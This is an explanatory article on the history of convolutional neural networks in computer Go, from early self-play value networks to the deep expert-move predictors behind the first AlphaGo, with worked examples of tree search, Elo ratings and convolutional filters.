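# Convolutional neural networks in Go and the architecture of the early AlphaGo

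## Background on Go, tree search and convolutional networks

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google, developed AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui, a professional player, by five games to none. No program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board before without a head start. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes its design. Two kinds of deep convolutional neural network, the type of model that had recently transformed image recognition, guide a search through possible continuations of the game. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, and a value network gives a position a single number that predicts who will win.

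Researchers had been training convolutional networks on Go since 1994, and programs without them had already reached a strong amateur level when DeepMind started. DeepMind soon surpassed its 2015 design, and by October 2017 it had a version that won 89 of 100 games against the AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, that May.

### The game and its ranks

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid of 19 × 19 lines, which has 361 points. Black goes first, and stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it. Most rulesets forbid a move that leaves the player's own stones without a liberty. The opponent therefore cannot capture a group that encloses two separate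 empty points, called eyes, because a stone placed in either one would have no liberty and would capture nothing.

The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese rules, which DeepMind used, each side scores the points that its stones occupy or surround. Japanese rules count surrounded points and captured stones, but the winner is almost always the same.

The ko rule prevents a loop in which each side keeps retaking the same single stone. Clark and Storkey (2014) explain in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* that, in its simplest form, the rule forbids a player from recreating the position from their own previous turn. Stronger versions, which most rulesets include, forbid recreating any earlier position. A player who may not retake at once usually makes a threat elsewhere on the board. If the opponent answers it, the position has changed and the capture becomes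 legal. The outcome of a small local fight can therefore depend on how many threats each side has elsewhere.

A ladder is a forced sequence in which the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to one liberty and the defender adds a stone to get back to two, so that the stones form a staircase across the board. If the staircase reaches the edge, the defender loses the group, which has grown with every step. If one of the defender's stones already stands in its path, even in the opposite corner from where the ladder began, the group connects to it and escapes, and the attacker is left with a string of weak stones.

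Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points called komi. DeepMind set komi at 7.5, and the half point rules out a draw. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and puts several handicap stones on the board before White's first move. Amateur ranks start at about 30 kyu for beginners, count down to 1 kyu, and then go up from 1 dan. A difference of one amateur rank corresponds to roughly one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, which spans only two or three stones in total. Much of the research on computer Go uses the ranks of KGS, an online server where programs and people play each other.

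### Why a full search fails

Go has no dice and no hidden cards, so every position has a definite result under perfect play. Write v\*(s) for that result as the player to move would have it, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the game is over, the score settles the value. Otherwise

v\*(s) = the largest value of −v\*(s′) over all positions s′ that one legal move can reach.

The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent, whose win is the player's loss. In principle, a program could start from all finished games and work backwards to the present position, a method called minimax search.

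The number of possible games makes exhaustive search infeasible. With b legal moves in a typical position and d moves in a typical game, the tree has about b^d lines of play. Silver and colleagues estimate b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, or some 10¹²³ lines, and b at about 250 and d at about 150 for Go, or some 10³⁶⁰. These averages are rough. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gives 200 moves and 300 turns for Go, yet the same total of 10³⁶⁰. The difference doesn't matter in practice, since even the chess tree is far too large for any computer to search in full.

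Game programs reduce both the breadth and the depth of the search tree. A policy, which assigns probabilities to moves, reduces the breadth because the program concentrates on likely moves and neglects the rest. A value function reduces the depth because the program stops after some number of moves and estimates the result instead of searching further. Ten candidate moves per position and ten moves of lookahead would leave 10¹⁰ lines, which is manageable. The remaining difficulty is making the policy and value function accurate. If the policy excludes the winning move, the search cannot find it, and if the value estimates are poor, the search will favour positions that only look good.

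In chess, a decent value function is easy to write, because adding up each side's remaining pieces, with a few corrections for their placement, gives a good idea of who is ahead. Go has no such simple measure. Both sides have nearly the same number of stones for most of the game, and a player who is behind in secure territory may have stones that will become valuable a hundred moves later. Gelly and colleagues rated the best hand-made evaluation functions for Go at beginner level. Many researchers considered a good one out of reach, so for about a decade the strongest programs did not use one.

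### Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs instead used rollouts to judge a position. In a rollout, the program plays fast, rough moves for both sides until the game ends and records who won. One result means very little, but the average of a thousand gives some idea of which side has the easier task. The moves must be partly random. Gelly and colleagues point out that a deterministic policy that errs in one position out of ten would play the same flawed game every time, whereas random variation reduces the effect of any particular mistake.

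In 2006 Rémi Coulom, the author of the Go program Crazy Stone, combined rollouts with a growing tree of moves and named the result Monte Carlo tree search. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári supplied a principled rule for choosing which branch to examine next in the same year. For each move a in a position s, the program stores N(s, a), the number of simulations that have gone through the move, and W(s, a), the number of those that Black won. When Black is to move, the simulation follows the move with the highest score

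Z(s, a) = W(s, a) / N(s, a) + C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)),

where N(s) is the total number of simulations over all moves from s and C is a constant that the programmer tunes. The fraction is the win rate so far. The term with the square root is a bonus for moves with few visits, whose win rates are still unreliable. When White is to move, the program subtracts the bonus and takes the lowest score. This version of the search has the name UCT, for upper confidence bounds applied to trees.

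Gelly and colleagues illustrate one simulation with a small tree. Let C be 0.5, and suppose the tree already contains every legal move along the way (in plain UCT, an untried move always takes priority). Black has three moves and has won 0 of 1 simulations after a₁, 6 of 7 after a₂ and 2 of 3 after a₃. The scores are 0.77, 1.15 and 1.11, so the simulation plays a₂. White has two replies, after which Black has won 3 of 4 and 2 of 2 simulations. Subtracting the bonus gives these replies scores of 0.42 and 0.53, and the simulation plays the reply with the lower score. It selects two more moves in the same way and reaches a position with no recorded continuation.

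From there a rollout finishes the game. Suppose Black loses. The program adds one visit and no win to every move on the path, so a₂ now has 6 wins in 8 visits. It also adds the first new position of the rollout to the tree, with 0 wins in 1 visit. In the next simulation, the score of a₂ has fallen to 1.03 and that of a₃ has risen to 1.12, so the program chooses a₃. With C at 1, it would have chosen a₃ one simulation earlier. Over many thousands of simulations, the tree grows deep along the promising lines and stays shallow everywhere else.

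When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits. This is usually, but not always, the move with the best win rate (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012, *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*). The program Erica kept searching whenever the two moves differed, and this alone raised its share of games won against GNU Go, a free program of the older kind, from 47% to 55%.

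Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT finds the best move if it runs long enough. This guarantee is of little practical use in Go, where the tree is so large that most positions in it receive only a few visits. The strong programs all relied on extra knowledge. They learned from expert games which small patterns of stones tend to attract a move, and used those patterns to guide both the search and the rollouts. A more careful rollout policy can still weaken the program, because each rollout takes longer and, if the policy becomes too predictable, its errors stop averaging out.

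Even so, progress was fast. Before 2006 the strongest programs were ranked about 6 kyu on KGS. Within five years the program Zen had reached 4 dan there, among the top 5% of some 30,000 ranked players. Programs also needed smaller handicaps to beat professionals. MoGo won with nine handicap stones in 2008 and seven in 2009, Zen with six in 2010, and Crazy Stone with four in 2013. In 2014 Crazy Stone, then ranked 6 dan on KGS, played a match without handicap against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6 dan amateur. It won the first game by 1.5 points but lost the match. Clark and Storkey judged the best programs of that year equal to very strong amateurs but still weaker than professionals.

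### Elo ratings

Ranks are too coarse for comparing programs that differ by one component, so researchers use Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. The number 400 is a convention from chess. According to University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of players, and Arpad Elo wanted a gap of that size to mean a win rate of about 75%. A divisor of 400 gives 76%.

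Silver and colleagues state in the 2016 AlphaGo paper that a gap of 230 rating points corresponds to a 79% chance of winning, or roughly one amateur dan rank on KGS. The formula above also gives 79%, but the one printed in their methods section gives 64% because it uses the exponential function (base e ≈ 2.718) instead of the usual power of 10.

| Rating lead | Win rate with base 10 | Win rate with the printed formula |
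|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 56% |
| 230 | 79% | 64% |
| 400 | 91% | 73% |
| 800 | 99% | 88% |

The printed version is almost certainly a notation error. The ratings came from Coulom's program BayesElo, and his *Bayesian Elo Rating* gives the formula with base 10.

If one player wins every game, the results alone put no upper limit on the rating difference, so BayesElo starts from the assumption that players are fairly close and widens the gap as evidence comes in. In Coulom's example, a single win separates two players by 82 points, and ten wins out of ten separate them by 338. The rating of a program that rarely loses therefore depends partly on this assumption and on how many games it played.

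### Convolutional layers on a Go board

A neural network receives a Go position as a stack of feature planes, each a 19 × 19 grid of numbers. The simplest choice has one plane with a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone, and another for the opponent's stones. A convolutional layer processes the stack with filters. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights for each input plane and a single bias. At every point of the board, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers in the 3 × 3 window around that point, adds up the products and the bias, and writes the result at the same point of an output plane. A rectifier, the function max(0, x), then replaces negative results with zero. A layer with 50 filters produces 50 output planes, which become the input to the next layer.

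Windows at the edge extend past the board. Networks usually handle this with zero padding, which fills the positions outside the board with zeros so that the output is again 19 × 19. Without it, each 3 × 3 layer would remove one line from every side, leaving a single point after nine layers. *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go* (2015) describes the arrangement that became standard in Go, with zero padding throughout, filters that move one point at a time, and a rectifier after every layer but the last. At the last layer, a function called softmax converts the 361 final numbers, one for each point where a stone might go, into probabilities that add up to 1.

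A filter simple enough to work out by hand has a weight of 1 on the four direct neighbours of a point, a weight of 0 on the diagonals and the centre, and a bias of −3. Apply it to the plane of the player's own stones. Where all four neighbours hold such stones, the sum is 4 − 3 = 1. With three stones it is 0, and with two it is −1, which the rectifier turns into 0. The output plane has a 1 at every point that the player's stones enclose on all four sides and a 0 elsewhere. A weight of −1 on the centre would exclude points where the player already has a stone. No enemy stone could stand there, since it would have no liberties, so the remaining 1s mark small eyes, or at least candidates for them. (Whether an eye is sound also depends on the diagonal points.)

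The weights of a real network are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts them little by little until the output fits the examples. The resulting filters are seldom as easy to interpret as this one.

Later layers can combine features detected by earlier layers. For example, a second 3 × 3 filter, with nine weights of 1 and a bias of −1, can take the plane of eyes as input. Its output is positive only where the window contains at least two eyes, which hints at a group that cannot be captured. Each value in this second plane depends on a 5 × 5 area of the board, called its receptive field, because each of the nine values beneath it depends on a 3 × 3 area. Each further 3 × 3 layer extends the field by one line on every side, so n layers give a field of (2n + 1) × (2n + 1) points. An output at the centre of a 19 × 19 board can depend on every point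 after nine such layers, while one at a corner needs eighteen.

Larger filters cover a given area of the board in fewer layers but need more weights. One 7 × 7 filter on a single plane has 49 weights, while three successive 3 × 3 filters cover the same area with 27. Stacking the smaller filters also gives three rectifiers instead of one, which lets them express more complicated patterns. In Clark and Storkey's experiments, deep networks with many small filters were more accurate for the same running time than networks with fewer, larger ones.

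Convolutional networks suit Go mainly because they use the same weights at every point on the board. A shape that captures two stones in the upper left does the same in the lower right, so a network that has learned the shape in one place has learned it everywhere, at least away from the edge. Sharing weights also greatly reduces their number. Connecting every point of one plane to every point of another takes 361 × 361 = 130,321 weights, while a 3 × 3 filter takes nine weights and a bias. Clark and Storkey also tried networks without convolution, which were much harder to train and gave worse results. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Chris Maddison and colleagues reasoned that a technique with such large gains in image recognition might do well in other "visual" domains, including Go.

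Unlike one wrong pixel in a photograph, which rarely changes what the picture shows, one extra stone in Go can reverse the outcome of a fight. The network therefore has to learn a function with many abrupt jumps.

The edge of the board causes problems from the first layer on. An eye on the side has only three neighbours, so the filter in the worked example gives it 3 − 3 = 0. Zero padding and empty points are identical in the input, so the filter cannot detect that the fourth neighbour is off the board. Clark and Storkey added a plane that is 0 on the board and 1 in the padding around it. If the filter also has a weight of 1 on the four neighbours in that plane, an eye on the side scores 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 and an eye in the corner scores 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, the same as in the middle.

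Under the ko rule, two identical arrangements of stones can have different legal moves, depending on the previous move. Clark and Storkey gave the forbidden point its own input plane, although a ko restriction applied to only 2.4% of the moves in their dataset of professional games.

Distance is a harder problem. A long chain of stones may have its only liberty fifteen lines away from where the opponent is attacking. Information passes along the chain by one point per 3 × 3 layer, so a shallow network cannot count the liberties of such a chain. Ladders are harder still, because the outcome depends on both distant stones and a long sequence of forced moves. A network would need enough layers to cover the board and to work through the sequence. It is far easier to have ordinary program code count the liberties and play out the ladder, then give the network the results as additional feature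 planes, as Silver and colleagues did for AlphaGo.

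## Small convolutional networks in Go, 1994 to 2008

Convolutional networks were first used in Go research in 1994, twelve years before Monte Carlo tree search, to provide the value function that Go programs lacked. The best programs of the time relied on hand-written rules and played barely above beginner level. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994), Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski tried to replace these rules with temporal difference learning, which had just succeeded in backgammon. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon had learned backgammon by playing against itself and had become competitive with the best human players.

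### Learning who will own each point

Nobody labels the positions in the middle of a game as good or bad. Temporal-difference learning gets around this by using each position to correct the evaluation of the one before it. Let f(x_t) be the network's evaluation of the position at move t. One move later the network gives f(x_{t+1}), which is usually a little better informed because the game is closer to its end. The error is

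δ_t = r_t + f(x_{t+1}) − f(x_t),

where r_t is a reward that stays at zero until something definite happens, such as the end of the game. Training then changes each weight in proportion to δ_t multiplied by the weight's effect on f(x_t).

Suppose the network evaluates one position at 0.2 and the next at 0.6. The error is 0.4, and training nudges the earlier evaluation up towards 0.6. At the end of the game, the real result replaces the next evaluation. Over many games, the results influence the evaluations of final positions, then of positions one move earlier, and so on. In self-play the network chooses the moves for both sides, so training requires no outside knowledge except the rules.

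Copying TD-Gammon directly gave poor results. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (2001) describe the attempt in a longer paper, *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods*. Their network connected every point on a 9 × 9 board to each of 40 hidden units, using about 3,300 weights, and a single output predicted the difference in score. It needed 659,000 training games to narrowly surpass Wally, a weak free program.

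Their second design had fewer than 500 weights and used what they knew about Go. In Go, unlike in chess, most stones stay where the players put them, so the final position shows who won each part of the board. The network therefore had one output for each point, trained to predict whether Black or White would end up with it. A finished game now gave a result for each of the 81 points instead of a single score.

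The convolutional network used the same weights everywhere on the board. To make it treat the two colours equivalently, Schraudolph and colleagues coded black stones as +1 and white stones as −1, and used an activation function whose output changes sign when its input does. Swapping all the colours then reverses every prediction exactly, so the network does not have to learn the same patterns separately for Black and White. They also tried to force the filters to respect the eight rotations and reflections of the board. This slowed learning for reasons they could not explain, so they trained without the constraint and applied the symmetries only when the network played.

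One learned filter, which connects the board directly to the outputs, is easy to interpret. It has a negative weight in the centre and positive weights around it, because a stone uses up one point of territory and helps secure the points nearby.

The program chose its moves by evaluating the position after each legal one. It surpassed Wally after 3,000 games of self-play, while the unstructured network had needed about 220 times as many. A network trained against Wally, with random moves mixed into Wally's play to keep the sides even, soon did better than one trained by self-play. After about 2,000 games, it began to adapt too closely to Wally and got worse against other opponents. Another 1,000 games against The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program, produced a network that could reliably beat Many Faces at level 2 or 3 out of 20, a setting that essentially turned off its deep lookahead.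 The researchers considered the test fair because their own program looked only one move ahead.

The network played the opening better than the later stages, when fights between groups decide the game. Its widest filters covered 17 × 17 points, enough to link any two points on the small board. But a filter gives a distant stone the same weight whether the stones in between connect it or cut it off. Schraudolph and colleagues recognised that the distance at which groups affect each other depends on the whole arrangement of stones, and planned a separate mechanism for predicting connections but did not build it.

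### NeuroGo and the connections between groups

Markus Enzenberger's program NeuroGo approached the same problem without a fixed grid. *The Integration of A Priori Knowledge into a Go Playing Neural Network* (Enzenberger, 1996) describes the design. The program first merges each chain of touching stones into a single unit and makes each empty point its own unit. Ordinary code then works out how the units are related, and the network connects only related units. The weight of a connection depends on the kind of relation, not on where the units lie. The network therefore shares weights as a convolution does, but over a graph that changes with every move.

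Enzenberger illustrates it with a 3 × 3 board on which one chain of seven stones surrounds two separate empty points. The nine points become three units, one for the chain and one for each empty point. Both empty points have the same relation to the chain, so they feed into it through the same weight, and two eyes contribute twice as much as one. The network can therefore learn that a chain with two eyes is safe, whatever its length or shape.

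Most of the relations measure distance as the number of empty points on the shortest path between two units. Another relation links chains that the opponent probably cannot separate. Two chains of one colour count as a group if they share two liberties, since the opponent can fill only one before the owner takes the other. One shared liberty is enough if an opposing stone placed there would be captured in a ladder. NeuroGo also received liberty counts and ladder results as inputs, and a conventional algorithm overrode the network wherever it could prove that stones were safe.

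NeuroGo learned only from self-play, using temporal differences. On the 9 × 9 board, Enzenberger's largest network, with 24 hidden neurons per unit, matched Many Faces at level 8 of 20 after about 4,500 games. Smaller networks came close but were less steady. He wrote that experiments on the full board would need large computing resources.

The 2003 version predicted eyes and connections as well as territory, and passed information between weakly connected groups. It also looked further ahead, using alpha-beta search, a form of minimax search that skips branches that cannot affect the result. According to *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, it equalled GNU Go on the 9 × 9 board but reached only about 13 kyu on 19 × 19. That is about seven ranks below the strongest programs of the time, though ranks from different sources are only roughly comparable.

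NeuroGo won a silver medal for 9 × 9 Go at the Computer Olympiad in Graz. Even so, Erik van der Werf wrote in his thesis, *AI techniques for the game of Go* (2004), that there had been no breakthrough like the one in backgammon. He doubted that one would come soon while networks learned mostly from self-play or weak opponents rather than from game records, which already contained centuries of human skill.

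### Predicting expert moves

Learning from game records turns Go into a simpler task. The program receives a position from a game between strong players and ranks the legal moves, and it is correct if it ranks the expert's move first. With about 250 legal moves, a random guess is right 0.4% of the time. Each game supplies about 200 examples with definite answers, and the program doesn't have to play any games itself to get them.

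Van der Werf used a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. It was not convolutional, and looked at one candidate move at a time through a list of features, including the stones and liberties nearby, the edge, possible captures and the distance to the opponent's last move. He trained it on pairs, each made up of the expert's move and a random move close by. If v_e and v_r are the network's scores for the two, the error is

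(v_r + ε − v_e)² when v_r + ε > v_e, and zero otherwise,

with ε a small margin. The weights therefore change only if the expert's move fails to come out clearly ahead. On 52 Japanese title games, the network ranked 25% of the professionals' moves first, 45% in its top three and 80% in its top twenty.

Programs with no neural network at all did better. Stern, Herbrich and Graepel (2006) harvested patterns of stones from 181,000 expert games for *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go* and predicted 34% of professional moves. A year later Coulom, in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, reached 34.9% with only 652 games. His method treats every expert move as the winner of a contest against all the other legal moves, and each move as a team of features. Each feature has a strength γ, a team's strength is the product of its members' strengths, and

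P(move i) = γ_i / (γ_1 + γ_2 + … + γ_n).

A move's strength is the product of the strengths of its features. For example, a move has a strength of about 209 if it rescues a group from immediate capture (11.37), lies on the second line (1.49), is close to both the previous move (2.84) and the one before it (3.08), and falls in an area that either side might still win (1.41). The strength for distance from the previous move falls from 4.32 next to it to 0.21 on the far side of the board.

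In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair used convolutional networks to predict expert moves in *Mimicking Go Experts with Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their typical network had a layer of fifteen 7 × 7 filters followed by a single 5 × 5 filter, which gave one number for every point on the board. The first layer had 735 weights for each input plane, and the second had 375 in total. Each point also had its own bias, as in the 1994 network, so that the output could differ between the corner and the centre. The input included previous moves as well as the stones, which helps because experts often reply near the opponent's last move. The best single network predicted 34.6% of expert moves, and an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, reached 36.9%.

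| Predictor | What it used | Expert moves ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Werf | 100 hidden neurons, hand-made features | 25% |
| Stern and colleagues | Patterns from 181,000 games | 34% |
| Sutskever and Nair, single network | Two convolutional layers | 34.6% |
| Coulom | 16,780 shapes and nine other features | 34.9% |
| Sutskever and Nair, ensemble | Several convolutional networks | 36.9% |

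The researchers tested on different games, some played by professionals and some by strong amateurs, so differences of a point or two mean little. Convolutional networks had matched the pattern methods with hardly any built-in knowledge of Go, but had not clearly surpassed them.

### Why a third of the moves was not enough

None of these predictors could play well by itself. Van der Werf let his network play its first choice in games against GNU Go, and it lost every one. It made many good moves in the opening and middle game, then lost large groups in fights it could not follow. It was also too passive and tended to answer GNU Go's last move when it should have taken the initiative elsewhere. Coulom found that his patterns, used in the same way, made "a terribly weak Go player" prone to huge blunders.

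A program that fails to predict two expert moves in three may still choose good moves in some of those positions, because strong players often disagree about equally good moves. The misses that matter most are the few that lose the game outright. If each move had a 2% chance of being such a mistake, the program would get through 100 moves without one only 13% of the time. Avoiding these mistakes requires reading out fights, but a program can predict many expert moves without reading, by favouring common shapes close to the last stone. The training games also contain few of the odd positions that arise after a weak player's mistake, and van der Werf warned that his network was unreliable in such positions.

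The same predictions were far more valuable with something else to catch the blunders. Van der Werf, then a strong kyu player, tried choosing his moves from the network's top ten and beat GNU Go even after giving it five handicap stones. With the top twenty he won a game against nine. Coulom put Monte Carlo tree search in the human's place. His program Crazy Stone used simple patterns to choose the moves in its rollouts and the full set to narrow the tree. It searched only the highest-rated moves at first and added others slowly as the simulations accumulated. These are its results on the full board:

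| Use of the patterns | Minutes per game | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0% |
| In the rollouts | 32 | 0% |
| In the rollouts and to narrow the tree | 32 | 37.5% |
| In the rollouts and to narrow the tree | 128 | 57.1% |

The networks were too small to cover much of a fight. Each output in Sutskever and Nair's network, which applied a 7 × 7 filter and then a 5 × 5 filter, depended on an area of 11 × 11 points, about a third of the board. Two layers also left little room for combining features, such as working out first which stones connect and then whether the resulting group can live. Van der Werf found that enlarging the area around each candidate move reduced errors only until it covered about 30 points. Beyond that, errors rose because 100,000 examples were too few for the extra weights.

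Limited computing power also kept much of this research on small boards. In van der Werf's collection of professional games, players on the 9 × 9 board made about 51 moves with 56 legal choices each, against 220 moves with 248 choices on the full board. A program that evaluates every legal move therefore evaluates about 19 times as many positions per game on the full board. Each position also has 4.5 times as many points, so a full-sized game takes some 85 times as much computation. Blair's *Learning the game of Go with Internal Symmetry Networks*, submitted in 2009, reported 860,000 games of self-play on the 9 × 9 board, which took one desktop computer five days for a network with 714 free weights. By the same rough count, that training would have taken more than a year on the full board.

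Learning from expert records avoided most of that work, but playing well also required larger networks. In 2014 Maddison and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 16 filters per layer that predicted 37.5% of expert moves, about the same share as the 2008 ensemble. It won 3.4% of its games against GNU Go, while their 12-layer network won 97%.

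## Deep networks that predict expert moves, 2014 to 2015

Two groups, working independently, published much larger networks in December 2014. Clark and Storkey built theirs at the University of Edinburgh. The other group was Maddison at the University of Toronto, Aja Huang and David Silver at DeepMind, and Sutskever, by then at Google Brain, another Google research group. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), Google dates the AlphaGo project to 2013, when Silver and Huang began it, and Maddison joined in 2014.

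Both groups borrowed their method from image recognition, where deeper convolutional networks had cut the error rate on a standard test from 15.3% in 2012 to 7.0% in 2014. Graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, made such networks affordable. The task was still to predict expert moves, as in 2008. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error

−log p,

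where p is the probability that the network gave to the move the expert actually played. An expert move with a probability of 10% costs 2.3, and one with 50% costs 0.7.

### Eight layers without the previous move

Clark and Storkey's best network had seven convolutional layers, the first with 7 × 7 filters and the rest with 5 × 5. The number of filters fell from 64 in the early layers to 32 in the last ones. An eighth layer connected every output of the last convolutional layer to every point on the board. Of the eight input planes, three marked the player's own stones with one, two, or at least three liberties, three did the same for the opponent's stones, and the other two marked a ko restriction and the edge of the board.

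Clark and Storkey deliberately left out the previous moves, although these are excellent clues. Without them, the accuracy of Sutskever and Nair's network had fallen from 34.6% to 21.8%. Clark and Storkey worried that a network with this information would learn to play near the last stone instead of learning to read the position. That habit would also do harm when the network played opponents much weaker than the experts in the training data. The best move also doesn't depend on how the position arose, except through ko.

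Clark and Storkey's most effective technique built the board's symmetry into the weights. When the board is reflected, the best move is reflected with it, and a network has to learn this from examples unless its design guarantees it. They made every filter symmetric about its horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines. In a 3 × 3 filter, the four corners share one weight, the four sides share another, and the centre has its own, so three weights replace nine. In a 5 × 5 filter, 6 weights replace 25. The last layer held about nine tenths of the network's weights, and the same constraint cut that layer's weights to roughly an eighth. Training on all eight reflections and rotations of each position could have taught the network the same symmetry, but would have taken almost a month on their single GPU instead of four days.

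To measure what each technique contributed, they trained a smaller, five-layer network and removed one technique at a time. With every technique included, it predicted 36.8% of expert moves. Accuracy fell to 35.0% without the symmetric weights and to 35.7% without the liberty counts. Removing the ko plane lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Removing the edge plane did not change accuracy, but the network then ranked the expert's move slightly lower on average.

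They trained the full network twice, on different collections of games. GoGoD, short for Games of Go on Disk, contains professional games with long thinking times. The KGS games came from high-ranked players on the server, who usually played much faster. Each collection gave about 16.5 million positions. Each trained network then played 200 games against GNU Go and 200 against Fuego, a free program that used Monte Carlo tree search. The networks always chose their top move without looking ahead.

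| Network and training games | Expert moves ranked first | Wins against GNU Go, Chinese rules | Wins against GNU Go, Japanese rules | Wins against Fuego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, KGS | 44.4% | 86% | 85% | 12% |
| 8 layers, GoGoD | 41.1% | 87% | 91% | 14% |
| 5 layers, GoGoD | 36.8% | 71% | 67% | not tested |

The earlier records for prediction accuracy were 40.9% on KGS and 36.9% on GoGoD. The wins against GNU Go were the bigger change, since van der Werf's network had lost every game against it. Clark and Storkey estimated their networks' strength at about 4 or 5 kyu, though only from games against other programs.

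The network trained on KGS games predicted moves more accurately than the one trained on professional games, but played slightly worse. Amateurs' moves seem easier to predict than professionals', so prediction accuracies from the two collections are not comparable. A network that imitates fast games also learns the mistakes in them.

### Twelve layers and the player's rank

*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports results from 160,000 KGS games containing 29.4 million positions. Although its abstract describes the games as professional, the players were KGS users of varying rank. Maddison and his co-authors kept 2 million positions for testing and split the data by game, so no test position came from a game used for training.

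Their network received 36 feature planes:

| Feature | Planes | What it tells the network |
|---|---|---|
| Stone colour | 3 | Which points are black, white or empty |
| Liberties | 4 | Whether a group has 1, 2, 3 or more liberties |
| Liberties after the move | 6 | How many liberties a stone placed there would have |
| Legality | 1 | Whether the player may move there |
| Turns since | 5 | How recently a player moved there |
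| Capture size | 7 | How many stones a move there would capture |
| Ladder move | 1 | Whether a move there captures stones in a ladder |
| Rank | 9 | The KGS rank of the player to move |

Ordinary code computed most of these planes from the rules. Unlike Clark and Storkey, DeepMind's group included the previous moves. The group reused the KGS data and most of these inputs for AlphaGo's policy networks in 2015.

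The nine rank planes let the network learn general patterns from players of every dan rank and adjust its predictions to the rank. KGS has many more games by low dan players than by high ones, so a network trained on all of them without rank information would mostly imitate the weaker players, while one trained only on the best players' games would have far fewer examples. The researchers filled the plane for the player's rank with 1s and the other eight with 0s. When the network played, they set the rank to 9 dan.

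To test the effect, they had the network imitate different ranks against a fixed 10-layer network that had no rank input. It won 49.2% of games as a 1 dan, 60.1% as a 5 dan and 67.9% as a 9 dan. The gap between 1 dan and 9 dan is about 135 Elo points, or little more than half an amateur rank, so setting the input to 9 dan did not make the network play at 9 dan strength. Imitation has since become much more refined. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) describes KataGo HumanSL, a network from the makers of the open-source Go program KataGo that takes both players' ranks and the date of the game as inputs.

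DeepMind's largest network had 12 convolutional layers, with 5 × 5 filters in the first layer, 3 × 3 filters in the rest, and between 64 and 192 filters per layer. Every layer kept the full 19 × 19 grid. Image-recognition networks usually shrink the grid by pooling, which replaces each small block of values with a single one, such as the largest. Pooling makes a network less sensitive to the exact position of an object in a photograph. In Go, moving a stone by one point can decide whether a group lives, and the network has to output an exact point. Facebook researchers tried pooling a year later and found that it made their network worse.

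The last layer produced two sets of probabilities, one for when Black is to move and one for White. The network had 2.3 million weights. The group trained it on 50 GPUs, each processing its own batches of positions, and applied a random reflection or rotation to each example.

### What depth added

The group trained several networks of this design and played each one, without search, against GNU Go at its highest level. The last column gives the Elo differences calculated from the win rates with the base-10 formula.

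| Layers | Filters per layer | Expert moves ranked first | Games won against GNU Go | Elo lead over GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% | −581 |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% | 84 |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 293 |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% | 501 |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% | 616 |

Width accounts for the jump from 3.4% to 61.8%, because the two smallest networks have the same depth. Going from 3 to 12 layers at the same width then added about 530 points, more than two amateur ranks. Even the last two layers seem to have been worth about 115 points, although accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points. (The Elo figures at the bottom of the table are uncertain by 60 points or so, since a program that wins nearly every game leaves little to measure.)

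Adding layers widens the receptive field, from about 9 × 9 points with three layers to 27 × 27 with twelve, and also gives the network more steps for combining features. Because each added layer did both, the experiments cannot separate the two effects.

The results also explain the conflicting earlier findings on symmetric filters. Forcing filters to respect the symmetries had slowed learning in the 1994 network but raised Clark and Storkey's accuracy by almost 2 percentage points. Maddison's group found that it raised a 3-layer network from 43.3% to 44.3% but did not improve a 6-layer one (49.4% against 49.6%). A symmetric filter gives the left and right neighbours of a point the same weight, so it cannot detect on its own which side an attack comes from. A small network probably gains more from having fewer weights to learn than it loses from this restriction, while a large one trained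 on 29 million positions can learn the symmetry from the data. The group also trained on randomly reflected positions, which Clark and Storkey had not done, so symmetric filters had less to add.

Huang, a 6 dan amateur, correctly predicted 52% (±5.8 points) of the moves in a sample of the test positions. The network's 55% was therefore about as good as a strong player's accuracy. The network ranked the expert's move among its top ten 94% of the time, so a search could skip most of the 250 legal moves and rarely miss the expert's choice.

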